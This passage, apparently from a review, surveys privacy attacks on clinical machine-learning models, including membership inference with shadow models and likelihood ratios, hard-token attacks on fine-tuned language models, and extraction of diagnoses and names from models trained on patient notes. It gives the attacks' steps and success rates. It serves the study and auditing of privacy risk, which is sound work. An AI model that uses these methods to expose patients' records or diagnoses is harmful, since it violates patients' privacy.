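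*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that learns from examples how to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. The attacker collects records similar to the target model's training data and trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, each on a known subset of these records. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish each shadow model's responses to its own training records from its responses to the other records. To test a record, the attacker gives the classifier the target model's response to it.

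Running a shadow-model attack used to require some expertise, but AI agents can now do it. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four security tests, including a shadow-model attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote and ran all the code correctly in all 18 attempts, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. The models they tested used coded data and were much smaller than language models, for which training shadow models can be prohibitively expensive.

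The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), makes a separate comparison for each patient. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, set out the steps. The attacker trains many models, some with the patient's record and some without it, and notes how confident each is in the correct answer for that record. The attacker converts each confidence c to ln(c/(1 − c)), which makes the values roughly follow a normal distribution. This gives one bell curve for models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another for models that did not, with μ_out and σ_out. The attacker then finds the target model's value s on both curves and computes

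log [N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)],

where N is the height of the curve at s. A high result means that s is much more likely if the target trained on the record.

The two curves also show how exposed a patient is. If the attacker simply calls high values of s members, the AUC for that patient is

Φ((μ_in − μ_out)/√(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a patient with ordinary appendicitis gets a typical confidence of 89% from models that trained on his record and 88% from models that did not. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the converted scale, the AUC is 0.56. If the figures for the ferry pilot are 88% and 62%, his AUC is 0.98. A single threshold for everyone would miss this difference, because the pilot's confidence as a member is the same as the appendicitis patient's as a non-member.

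### Language models trained on notes

In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, an early study on clinical text, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston collection, and from UMass Memorial Health Care in Massachusetts. They had selected the UMass patients for having cancer or cardiovascular disease, so membership in that training set would reveal something about a patient's health. In each collection, they trained on 70% of the patients and held out the rest.

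The basic attack compared the loss on a snippet of a note with the average training loss. Stronger attacks used the model's internal values, including its gradients, which show how further training on the snippet would change each part of the model. The largest advantage was about 7%, for GPT-2 attacked through its gradients, compared with about 2% for smaller models. Even 7% is a weak signal. For example, with a true positive rate of 53.5% and a false positive rate of 46.5%, a positive result would raise the probability that a snippet was in the training data from 1% to only 1.15%.

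These figures are for single snippets, and the advantage grew when the attack averaged the loss over all of a patient's text. One snippet may have a low loss because it contains standard phrases, but this effect tends to average out over many snippets. The advantage also tended to be higher for patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses. A patient like the ferry pilot, with ten notes and a rare tumour, would therefore probably be more exposed than the 7% suggests.

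Vakili and Dalianis (2023), in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails for Pseudonymizing Data*, tested whether replacing names makes membership inference attacks harder. They attacked ClinicalBERT, which another team had trained on MIMIC-III notes with invented names, and used a model trained on biomedical papers as the reference. They took 236,114 passages containing names from the training data and made a second version of each with a different name. The second version simulates a case where the attacker has a note with the patient's real name, but the model was trained on a copy with an invented one.

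Changing the names made little difference, because the attack could still detect membership from the rest of the text. The AUC was 0.882 when the names matched the training data and 0.865 when they did not, and the share of members that the attack found fell from 56.6% to 54.8%.

These results are far higher than Jagannatha and colleagues' 7%, perhaps partly because the attack used a reference model. They also show how hard it is for an attacker to choose a threshold. Vakili and Dalianis set theirs so that 10% of notes from the 2014 i2b2 collection would be false positives. On the held-out MIMIC notes, the accuracy and recall they report imply a false positive rate of about 0.6%. The threshold was stricter than intended in this case, but an attacker who sets one using other hospitals' notes can't know in advance how often the results will be wrong.

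### A classifier that assigns diagnosis codes

A model can reveal membership even if it never produces text. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier on de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to predict which of the 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes applied to each patient. The classifier outputs 50 probabilities for each summary, and their attack used only these.

| Notes in training set | Maximum length in tokens | Attacker's advantage | Attack AUC | Coding performance (F1) |
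|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,066 | 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 8,066 | 1,500 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 6,050 | 4,000 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 6,050 | 1,500 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 4,033 | 4,000 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 4,033 | 1,500 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

An attack's advantage is the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags. An advantage of 0.47 could mean, for example, that the attack flags 70% of members and 23% of non-members. In that case, if half the candidates are members, about three quarters of those flagged are members, but if only 1% of candidates are members, about 3% of those flagged are.

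Cutting the notes to 1,500 tokens lowered the advantage but also reduced the classifier's performance. Halving the number of notes lowered the advantage slightly more, with little loss of performance. This is surprising because models usually overfit more when they have fewer examples. For that reason, a hospital should not count on a smaller training set to protect its patients.

The paper's preprint, *De-identification is not always enough* (2024), explains why these figures are close to a worst case. A real attacker would have to train a shadow model on similar notes and hope that it behaved like the target. Sarkar and colleagues instead used the target as its own shadow model. They took its outputs for 1,729 members and 1,729 non-members, trained the attack on half of these outputs, labelled by membership, and tested it on the other half. A hospital could use this method to estimate how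 much its model could leak, but an outsider would probably do less well with it. The attack also requires all 50 probabilities, so Sarkar and colleagues advise against giving users full access to them when membership is sensitive.

Sarkar and colleagues then tested whether synthetic notes would prevent the attack. They extracted up to 1,000 key phrases from each of 4,033 real notes, had GPT-3.5 write a synthetic note using each set, and trained the classifier only on the synthetic notes. In this experiment, a member is a patient whose real note supplied the phrases. The attacker has that real note but never sees the synthetic one.

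The synthetic notes gave little protection. For a classifier trained on them, the membership inference advantage was 0.32 to 0.35, compared with 0.37 for one trained on the real notes, and the AUC was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.75. The classifier was also nearly as good at coding, with an F1 score of 0.66 to 0.68 instead of 0.69. Using 250 phrases per note instead of 1,000 lowered the advantage by at most 0.03, probably because 250 phrases still contain much of a patient's medical history. These results apply to synthetic notes that each retell one real note, and may not hold for notes from a model that never had access to the patients' records.

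### Does the attack measure the effect of removing names?

Vakili and Dalianis draw a different lesson from their experiments than Sarkar and colleagues do. They assume that a note is sensitive mainly because of the words that identify the patient. A model trained only on invented names can't leak a real one, which is a clear gain in privacy, yet the membership inference attack's score hardly changed. They conclude that such attacks may be inadequate for judging how well a model protects names.

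Sarkar and colleagues accept this conclusion but think it misses the purpose of the test, which is to find out whether a whole text was in the training data. In their view, Vakili and Dalianis's result shows that replacing names does not protect notes from membership inference. They also object that no realistic medical application would use only the sentences that contain names.

Both conclusions are right because they concern different threats. If the HIV clinic replaces the pilot's name before training a model, the model cannot reveal his name, but an attacker who has one of his letters may still be able to show that the clinic treated him. The score is useful for judging this risk of exposing who was treated, but nearly useless for judging whether a model could reveal names. A developer who used it to compare two de-identification tools might see no difference between them, even if one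 left far more names in the notes.

### Large language models

Early attacks on large language models mostly failed. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the standard attacks performed poorly on models trained on huge general collections of text. One reason is that a text outside the training data may share many phrases with texts in it, so the model predicts it well too, which makes members and non-members hard to tell apart.

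Hospitals are more likely to fine-tune such a general model, which means training it further on a small collection of their own records. Each patient's record then makes up a larger share of the training data, and an attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

Llemr, a fine-tuned clinical model that answers questions about patients' records, leaked very little when Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked it in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*. Its developers had trained it on coded events from MIMIC-IV, such as laboratory tests and prescriptions, and on pairs of questions and answers about them. The average loss was 1.96 on 10,000 pairs from the training data and 2.22 on 10,000 other pairs, so the model typically gave each correct token a probability of 14% in the first group and 11% in the second.

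Individual pairs varied so much that this difference barely helped an attacker. The AUC was 0.54, and at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 1.5% of the members. An attack that focused on the tokens the model predicted least well did only slightly better (AUC up to 0.55).

Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, had much more success by combining hard tokens with a reference model. Their attack picks the 20 to 30 tokens in a note to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probability. The note's score is the fraction of these tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts better than the original model does, so 24 out of 30 gives a score of 0.8. The easy tokens add little, because both models predict them well whether or not the note was in the training data.

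They fine-tuned three models on one half of each of two public collections of clinical text and used the other half as non-members.

| Collection | Model | AUC | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius, synthetic notes | GPT-2 | 0.57 | 1.8% |
| Asclepius, synthetic notes | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.73 | 4.8% |
| Asclepius, synthetic notes | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.73 | 8.2% |
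| Augmented Clinical Notes | GPT-2 | 0.70 | 5.2% |
| Augmented Clinical Notes | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.88 | 38.4% |
| Augmented Clinical Notes | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.87 | 42.5% |

The models were trained for only one pass over the notes. A plain loss threshold reached an AUC of 0.82 for Llama on the second collection, so most of the leak did not depend on the new method. The contrast with Llemr therefore comes mainly from the models and their training data, although the two studies do not show which difference matters most. Neither collection consists of ordinary hospital records, so the rates for a hospital's own notes could be higher or lower.

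Attacks are still improving. Jawad and colleagues compared their attack with two others from 2026, EZ-MIA and WBC, which often identified more members at low false positive rates. A model that resists current attacks may be vulnerable to later ones, and a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

To use the hard-token attack, an attacker needs the model's probability for every token in the note, which a service that returns only text does not provide. The attacker also needs a reference model that splits text into the same tokens as the target. If the tokens differ, the attack does little better than guessing. Both requirements are easy to meet when a developer publishes a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model.

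### Patients whom averages hide

The figures so far are averages over many notes, so they can hide a few patients whom an attack identifies almost every time. Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning."

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, Nature, June 2026) measured the risk for each patient separately. Its seven datasets were two collections of chest X-rays, one each of mammograms, skin photographs and retinal images, a set of electrocardiograms, and coded emergency department records from the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data. The study did not use clinical notes.

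For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so every patient was in the training data of about 100 models. They calculated an AUC for each record with the formula for the two bell curves and used each patient's highest AUC as that patient's score, because recognising one record is enough to reveal membership.

Averaged over all records, the attack was barely better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and the attack was almost perfect for some of them. On the skin photographs, the attack did not reach an AUC of 0.95 for any patient when used against the smallest model. Against larger models, it reached that level for one patient in 10,000, then one in 1,000, and finally one in ten.

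Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity, but the last step, by far the largest, could also be due to higher image resolution. The last two figures come from the same type of model, but the second was obtained with images of twice the width and height. More detailed images may have made individual patients easier to memorise. If so, long and detailed notes could have a similar effect, which would fit with Sarkar and colleagues' finding that the attack did better on longer notes.

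The most vulnerable patients often belonged to small groups. Among the 1% of emergency records with the highest scores, patients insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, were 2.3 times as common as in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31% more common and patients with cancer 18% more common. Among the mammograms, findings that suggested cancer were nearly 13 times as common as expected, even though the models were trained only to estimate breast density.

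A likely explanation is that a model can learn what an ordinary mammogram looks like from thousands of others, but must learn more from an individual image when few others resemble it. Group size had only a weak to moderate correlation with risk, however, so it explained only part of the pattern.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites earlier studies in which memorisation by generative and fine-tuned medical models depended on how rare and distinctive a record was. Jagannatha and colleagues saw the same tendency in clinical notes, with models leaking more about patients who had rarer diagnoses.

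The highest scores in the Nature study may be somewhat too high. Jälkö and colleagues point out that when every model trains on half of the same fixed pool of patients, the training sets overlap more than independent samples would. This makes the models too similar, so the two bell curves are too narrow and the AUC is too high. Their simplest correction doubles both variances when each model uses half the pool, which would lower an AUC of 0.99 to 0.95 and one of 0.95 to 0.88. It can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from the training process rather than the choice of patients. Even after correction, the patients with the highest scores would be far more exposed than the average suggests.

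Nobody has yet published a comparable patient-by-patient audit of a model trained on clinical notes. Training 200 versions of a large language model for such an audit would cost far more than training Knolle and colleagues' standard models, which had only about 1.5 million parameters.

### Other differences between members and non-members

An attack can appear to detect membership when it is detecting some other difference between members and non-members, such as the years their notes come from. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs Are Rushing Nowhere*, argue that this problem undermines many published results on language models, because researchers often chose the non-members after the model's release. Researchers can run a simple check by training a classifier to separate the two groups from the text alone. If it succeeds, the attack's score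 can't all be due to memorisation.

The clinical studies differ in how well they avoid this problem. In Vakili and Dalianis's main comparison, every member passage contained a name, but the non-members were the general sample of held-out notes from their other tests. Part of the AUC of 0.88 could therefore reflect the difference between passages with names and other text. Their finding that changing the names hardly matters is more reliable, because both versions were compared with the same non-members.

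Knolle and colleagues attacked two published chest X-ray models, one trained on images from Stanford and the other on images from Boston. Using a single reference model and training none themselves, they reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. But the non-members for each model came from the other hospital, and a model may be more confident about any image from the hospital that supplied its training images. The AUCs may therefore partly reflect differences between the hospitals. Knolle and colleagues note that a real attacker would face such differences too.

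Their main experiment does not have this weakness, because each record is a member for some models and a non-member for others, so differences between patients cannot explain the result. Jagannatha and colleagues split the data by patient, which also makes the two groups comparable on average.

Similarities between the records of members and non-members can hide a leak. Jagannatha and colleagues observe that hospital notes contain many standard instructions and copied passages, so nearly identical text appears in both groups' records. An attack on such a passage will fail even if the model has memorised it.

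### What the attacker must already have

Most of these attacks require the attacker to have the patient's record, which seems to defeat their purpose. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, told MIT News that the risk of harm is very low if an attacker must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests.

The objection is strong when the attacker wants medical details but weaker when membership itself is the secret, as at the HIV clinic. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. The blood results alone may not show that a patient has cancer, but membership in the training data does.

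An attacker may also need less than the whole record. Jagannatha and colleagues consider their attacks practical for someone who has only a snippet of a patient's notes. Knolle and colleagues tested an attack on the emergency records in which the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack was less accurate overall but still worked well for some patients. An employer or a relative could know a patient's age and complaint, but probably wouldn't know the blood pressure a nurse recorded on arrival.

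Membership inference may depend less on a text's exact wording than on its facts. Nemecek and colleagues had a language model paraphrase their questions and answers while keeping the medical facts and numbers, and the attack did as well as before. But the attack had barely worked with the original wording, so this is weak evidence about attacks that do work.

An attacker might even be able to infer membership from a different record of the same patient. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records also shifts a model's predictions for that patient's future records, including some from after the patient's health had changed. The paper focuses on the risk of misdiagnosis, but it also suggests that an attacker with a recent record could detect that a model was trained on older ones.

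Patients can often obtain their own notes legitimately. If the ferry pilot suspected that his hospital had passed his letters to a company, he could use his own copies to run the same test on the company's model. If the false positive rate were 1%, the company could reply that the test would also flag one in every hundred patients whose letters it had never used.

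## Attribute disclosure experiments: learning a diagnosis or other fact

An attacker can learn a sensitive fact about a patient by inferring it from released text or by extracting it from a model trained on patients' notes. Someone who recognises HIV medicines in the ferry pilot's drug list has inferred his diagnosis. If an attacker gives a model the pilot's name and gets back a note that mentions HIV, the attacker may have extracted the diagnosis, but the model might have written the same thing about any man of his age. Experiments therefore need to compare an attacker's correct answers with what the attacker could have guessed without the patient's record. Only some do, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

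### Inferring facts from text

Language models can infer personal facts that a writer never states. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models Reddit users' posts and asked for details such as the users' location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Anonymisation software did little to prevent this, because the clues were in the ordinary content of the posts. Jiang and colleagues' models similarly predicted patients' sex and borough from redacted hospital notes.

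A clinical note usually states the diagnosis, so an attacker who has found the pilot's note doesn't need to infer it. The attacker does need to infer it when the hospital has deleted the diagnosis, or when the only text available is a letter from another department that never mentions it. The chance of success then depends on which clues remain in the text.

As part of a larger experiment in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 judge whether notes disclosed a particular condition, such as HIV or depression. A human annotator checked its judgments on 300 machine-written notes. Of the positive judgments, 29 of the 33 that cited the condition's name or a drug for it were correct, compared with 3 of the 18 that cited only symptoms.

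GPT-5 made the same mistake with real patients. In 186 cases it labelled a patient's file as disclosing a condition based on symptoms alone, and a reviewer overturned 118 of these labels. Poor sleep and low mood fit depression, but they also fit grief and chronic pain. Deleting the word "HIV" from the pilot's note would do little to hide his diagnosis while his drugs were still listed. If the hospital deleted both, an attacker might be able to make only a weak guess from his symptoms. Symptoms may be more revealing for other diseases, since four of the six conditions in this study were psychiatric.

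### Early attacks on word embeddings and BERT

The first attacks on models of clinical text used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector and give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* (Abdalla, 2020) showed that a file of embeddings can reveal which words appeared together in the original text, even though it contains only single words and numbers.

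The test used 400,000 consultation notes from ICES, an Ontario research institute that had already given the patients invented names. Abdalla treated these names as real, deleted 99% of them to imitate imperfect de-identification software, and trained embeddings on the result. The remaining text contained 1,054 separate first names and surnames, from 650 full names. These can form about 555,000 pairs, so random pairing would almost never produce one of the 650. Of the 600 pairs with the closest vectors, 411 (68.5%) were among the 650 full names with the best settings, and 8 were with the worst settings in the main comparison.

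Linking the names to diagnoses was much harder. Abdalla measured the distance between each patient's name and the words for different diagnoses. With one type of embedding, the distances to the patient's own diagnoses and to other diagnoses showed a statistically significant difference for 70% of patients. Oddly, the patient's own diagnoses were further from the name. The difference was clear on average but helped little in guessing a particular diagnosis. When Abdalla drew 30 diagnoses at random and picked the most likely one for each patient, the highest accuracy was 8%, rising to 15% with five guesses.

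The attacker also has to recognise which leftover words are patients' names. Abdalla already knew which words were names, but a real attacker would have to search the word list for them, and surrogates would make the search much harder. Abdalla estimates that an attacker could link a full name to a diagnosis for 0.02% to 0.15% of patients.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, had even less success with BERT. They filled the blanks in MIMIC-III with invented names and trained the model on the result. They then gave it a sentence that named a patient but left out the condition, and ranked thousands of diagnosis codes by how well each fitted the gap. This ranking had an AUC of 0.61, which is better than chance. Ranking the codes from most to least common, in the same order for every patient, gave an AUC of 0.93, so an attacker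 would have done better with hospital statistics than with the model.

In a second test, Lehman and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a patient had a condition from BERT's internal values for the patient's name and the condition. Its AUC was 0.92, and rose slightly to 0.93 when they removed the name. The classifier had learned which conditions were common and gained nothing from the name. When they trained a separate classifier for each condition, so that frequency could not help, the results were close to chance.

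MIMIC-III was a difficult target because only 0.3% of its sentences contained a patient's surname. But even putting the patient's name in front of every sentence raised the AUC of the fill-in test only to 0.62.

Lehman and colleagues did find possible evidence of leakage when they had a BERT model trained on the notes generate text. When a generated sentence contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a BERT model that had never trained on the notes. They considered this inconclusive because a model trained on intensive-care notes will mention intensive-care conditions more often, whoever the patient is. BERT is poorly suited to generating text, so they thought other kinds of model might leak more.

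### Models that continue a patient's record

Most current language models work by continuing a text, so an attacker can supply the beginning of a record and see whether the model produces the rest. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model had been fine-tuned on the records of 10,000 inpatients from Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut, to suggest diagnoses from a patient's history and laboratory results. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of its first suggestion for new patients from 48.6% to 54.8%.

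The researchers then gave the model the opening of each training record and counted how often its continuation matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row.

| Length of the opening | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 300 tokens | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

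When given a long opening, even the model that had never trained on the records matched 7.2% of them, presumably because clinical records contain standard phrases and repeated text. Fine-tuning still raised the rate about fourfold.

In the 10,000 continuations, Li and colleagues found 3,192 items of protected health information that also appeared in the patients' notes. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were places. The names include those of doctors, and a date or an age alone seldom exposes anyone. The total may also include items the model did not learn from the records, since a model without this training could guess some ages or copy them from the opening.

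Li and colleagues read 200 continuations that clearly overlapped with the original records and found 98 sensitive details outside the usual definition of protected health information. These included 19 mentions of substance use, 29 clinical findings, 7 drugs and 2 family traumas. Another 32 recorded only that a relative had supplied the patient's history. De-identification software would leave most of these details in the notes. The team also found 30 identifiers that its detection software had missed, but 23 of them were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor does not require a hospital to remove. Because the team chose the 200 continuations for their overlap with the originals, they do not show how common such details were among all 10,000.

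Stopping training early would not have prevented this. In a medical version of Llama 3, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the records, while the model was still improving. After the seventh pass, when its diagnoses were most accurate, the model reproduced part of 7.5% of the records when given their first 100 tokens. After the tenth, it reproduced part of 11.6%, and its diagnoses had become less accurate.

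Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues compared Meditron, another medical model, before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. Of the passages from a collection of clinical guidelines that at least one version reproduced, up to 87% were reproduced by both. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for a new task should therefore not assume that this removes notes memorised in earlier training.

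De-identification removes names from the notes but does not stop a model from memorising the rest. Given the first 50 tokens of a note, Me-LLaMA, which was trained partly on the de-identified notes in MIMIC-III, reproduced a passage of at least 30 tokens in 15.3% of cases. Its base model, Llama 2, did so in 0.1%. Some of the matches are probably standard wording, but someone who had the opening of the pilot's de-identified note might still obtain more of it from such a model, including his HIV status.

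### Extracting names

Hospitals often train models for tasks unrelated to patients' names, such as drafting follow-up plans. The names appear in the input notes but not in the text the model is trained to produce. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether an attacker could still extract the names. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on German discharge summaries from an orthopaedic department in Munich, then prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it generated the correct name next.

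Fine-tuning hardly changed the number of names the models recovered. The smallest Llama model produced one correct name before and one after. The largest model, a version of Google's Gemma, produced 51 before and 40 after. When the attacker also supplied the first letter of the name, the small Llama model's total rose from 25 to 91 after fine-tuning, but it was repeating the same few names more often, and the number of different names stayed at 15.

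Szep and colleagues obtained much larger numbers by counting any generated name that matched someone in the dataset. One model produced 3,272 matches before fine-tuning and 9,185 after. The number of names generated in the right place was low, but it is a better guide to harm. A surname that belongs to a different patient does not expose the patient in the passage, and a model can produce thousands of common surnames without having seen any hospital records.

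A name's frequency in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the team raised the learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

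De-identification software poses a special problem because developers have to train it on notes that still contain names. In *Named Entity Inference Attacks on Clinical LLMs*, Sutton, Bai and colleagues (2025) attacked AnonCAT, a de-identification model trained on 560 documents at University College London Hospitals. They passed text without names through AnonCAT and trained a second model to guess the missing names from AnonCAT's internal values. The second model's first guess was right about 2% of the time, and allowing up to ten guesses raised this to as much as 8%.

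This is weak evidence that AnonCAT leaks its training data. The names came from the American i2b2 notes of 2014, but AnonCAT had trained on British documents. The attack model had trained on 80% of the i2b2 files in the experiment. Sutton and colleagues split these by file, not by patient, and most patients have several notes in the collection, so some of the names the attack model predicted may have come from its own training files.

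### Attackers with different amounts of knowledge

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who already has the opening of the patient's record, which an employer or neighbour seldom has. But a neighbour may know the pilot's age and job, and a relative may see an appointment reminder. Ronaghi and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5, an open model with nine billion parameters, for three passes on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 American family practices. The notes still contained names and all other identifiers. Every patient had a record of at least one of six conditions: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV. The researchers selected these patients to study the people a leak would harm most. A model trained on all the practices' patients would have fewer such facts to reveal.

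For each test patient, the team gave the model what a particular attacker might know and had it write a clinical note. GPT-5 then judged whether the note attributed the condition to the patient, and a person reviewed every positive verdict that relied on symptoms alone. To avoid giving away the answer, the team deleted drugs for the condition from the medication lists and excluded patients if the part of the note given to the model already mentioned the condition.

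The table gives the AUROC for patients whose notes were in the training data.

| What the attacker supplies | Who might know it | Abortion | HIV | Average of six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same facts and the name | An acquaintance | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same facts, the name and some of the patient's drugs | A carer or pharmacist | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
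| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor, practice | Billing staff, or someone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | Someone with a piece of the note | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Appointment details, the reason and the history of the illness | Someone with a larger piece | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

An acquaintance who knew only public facts did little better than chance, even with the patient's name. Appointment details made the attack much more successful, and adding parts of the note did not improve it further on average. The attack worked less well for the most common conditions, scoring 0.67 for anxiety and 0.58 for depression when the attacker had the appointment details. About two thirds of the training patients had anxiety and about half had depression, so the model's output may have often included these conditions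 regardless of the patient.

The appointment details may have helped partly because of their format. Notes in this collection begin with the date, doctor and practice, and the team arranged the appointment details in the same way, so the model's input resembled the start of a real training note. The team presented the public facts as background information instead. An attacker who had the appointment details but did not know the layout of the notes might do less well.

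### How matched patients isolate the effect of training

The model may have reached an AUROC of 0.82 for HIV without memorising anyone's notes. HIV is more common in men and in some age groups, so a model could make a reasonable guess from a name and a date of birth. To separate guessing from memorisation, Ronaghi and colleagues assembled four groups of 100 patients for each condition.

| | Notes in the training data | Notes left out |
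|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 100 patients | 100 patients |
| Does not have it | 100 patients | 100 patients |

They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes, so the model could not use age or sex to tell which patients in the training data had HIV. It might still have used something else in the prompt, such as the name of a practice that treats many people with HIV. The patients whose notes the team left out of training provide a check, because any success with them had to come from the prompt or from general patterns. Subtracting their AUROC from that of the training patients leaves the part that depends on having the patient's own notes in the training data.

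With public facts alone, the average difference was zero. It was 0.02 when the attacker also had the name, and about the same with the medication list. With appointment details, it rose to 0.22 on average, and to 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. The AUROC for HIV was therefore about 0.50 for patients outside the training data, no better than guessing. The appointment details helped the attacker only because the model had trained on those patients' notes.

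This comes close to comparing what an attacker can learn with and without the pilot's record, but it uses a similar patient in place of the pilot. Training 200 models, as Knolle and colleagues did, would allow a comparison for the pilot himself. But one training run took Ronaghi and colleagues 282 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips, so 200 runs would take more than 56,000 hours. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim for models of coded records, and describes tests meant to distinguish harmful memorisation from what a model has learned about patients in general.

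The matching was imperfect for HIV. The balance of men and women differed by 0.43 standard deviations between the HIV-positive patients inside and outside the training data, whereas researchers usually aim for less than 0.1. The team also did not match patients on doctor or practice, although the prompt contained both. If the model had trained on many notes about one doctor's HIV patients, it might predict HIV for anyone who saw that doctor. The subtraction removes this effect only if the patients outside the training data saw the same doctors about as often.

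### How many patients the attack exposed

The AUROC excludes every patient for whom the model's output did not indicate whether the condition was present. If the model wrote a note about the pilot's knee and never mentioned HIV, that would not count as a failure of the attack. With appointment details, the AUROC covers 76 of the 200 training patients for abortion and 62 for HIV. Only about 12 of the 76 had no record of an abortion, and about 13 of the 62 did not have HIV, so both AUROCs are uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.84 to 0.98 for abortion and 0.70 to 0.93 for HIV.

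The number of patients the attack exposed is easier to interpret. The published scores and percentages imply the following counts for an attacker with appointment details.

| | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients with the condition | 101 | 91 |
| Of these, patients whom the output correctly exposed | 58 (57%) | 31 (34%) |
| Training patients without the condition | 99 | 109 |
| Of these, patients to whom the output wrongly attributed it | 1 | 0 |

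The attack missed many patients, but its positive results were nearly always right. If an attacker knew that the pilot's notes were in the training data and received a note saying that the pilot had HIV, he would have good reason to believe it.

The attack's positive results would be less reliable outside the experiment, where far fewer than half of patients have the condition. In the full training data, 7.8% of patients had a record of an abortion. Among 10,000 patients with abortions recorded at that rate, the attack would correctly expose about 450 and wrongly label about 90, so about 83% of its positive results would be right, compared with 98% in the test. For HIV, which 1% of the training patients had, the test was too small to give a useful figure. It had no false positives among 109 patients, but the true rate could still be nearly 3%. Among 10,000 patients, the attack would find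 about 34 of the 99 with HIV and could wrongly label up to about 270 others.

Some results for weaker attackers are also based on very small numbers. When the attacker supplied only public facts, just three outputs attributed HIV to a patient, and all three were correct.

### Template text and copied passages

Ronaghi and colleagues also measured how much of each generated note repeated the patient's training notes word for word, again counting runs of at least 30 tokens. The share rose from 4.8% with public facts to 85.6% when the attacker supplied the appointment details, the reason for the visit and the history of the illness. With appointment details alone, 95.9% of outputs contained a copied passage. Each of these outputs drew on an average of 2.8 of the patient's notes, so a prompt about one visit could reproduce text from several others.

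Much of the copied text revealed nothing. With appointment details, 36% of the memorised tokens were template text, such as headings and standard lists of symptoms that the patient did not have. The share was about 87.5% in the symptom-review section of the notes. Of the copied passages, 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of over 8,000 patients. A simple count of matching passages, like the one in Li and colleagues' table, gives a line about the absence of chest pain the same weight as a line about HIV.

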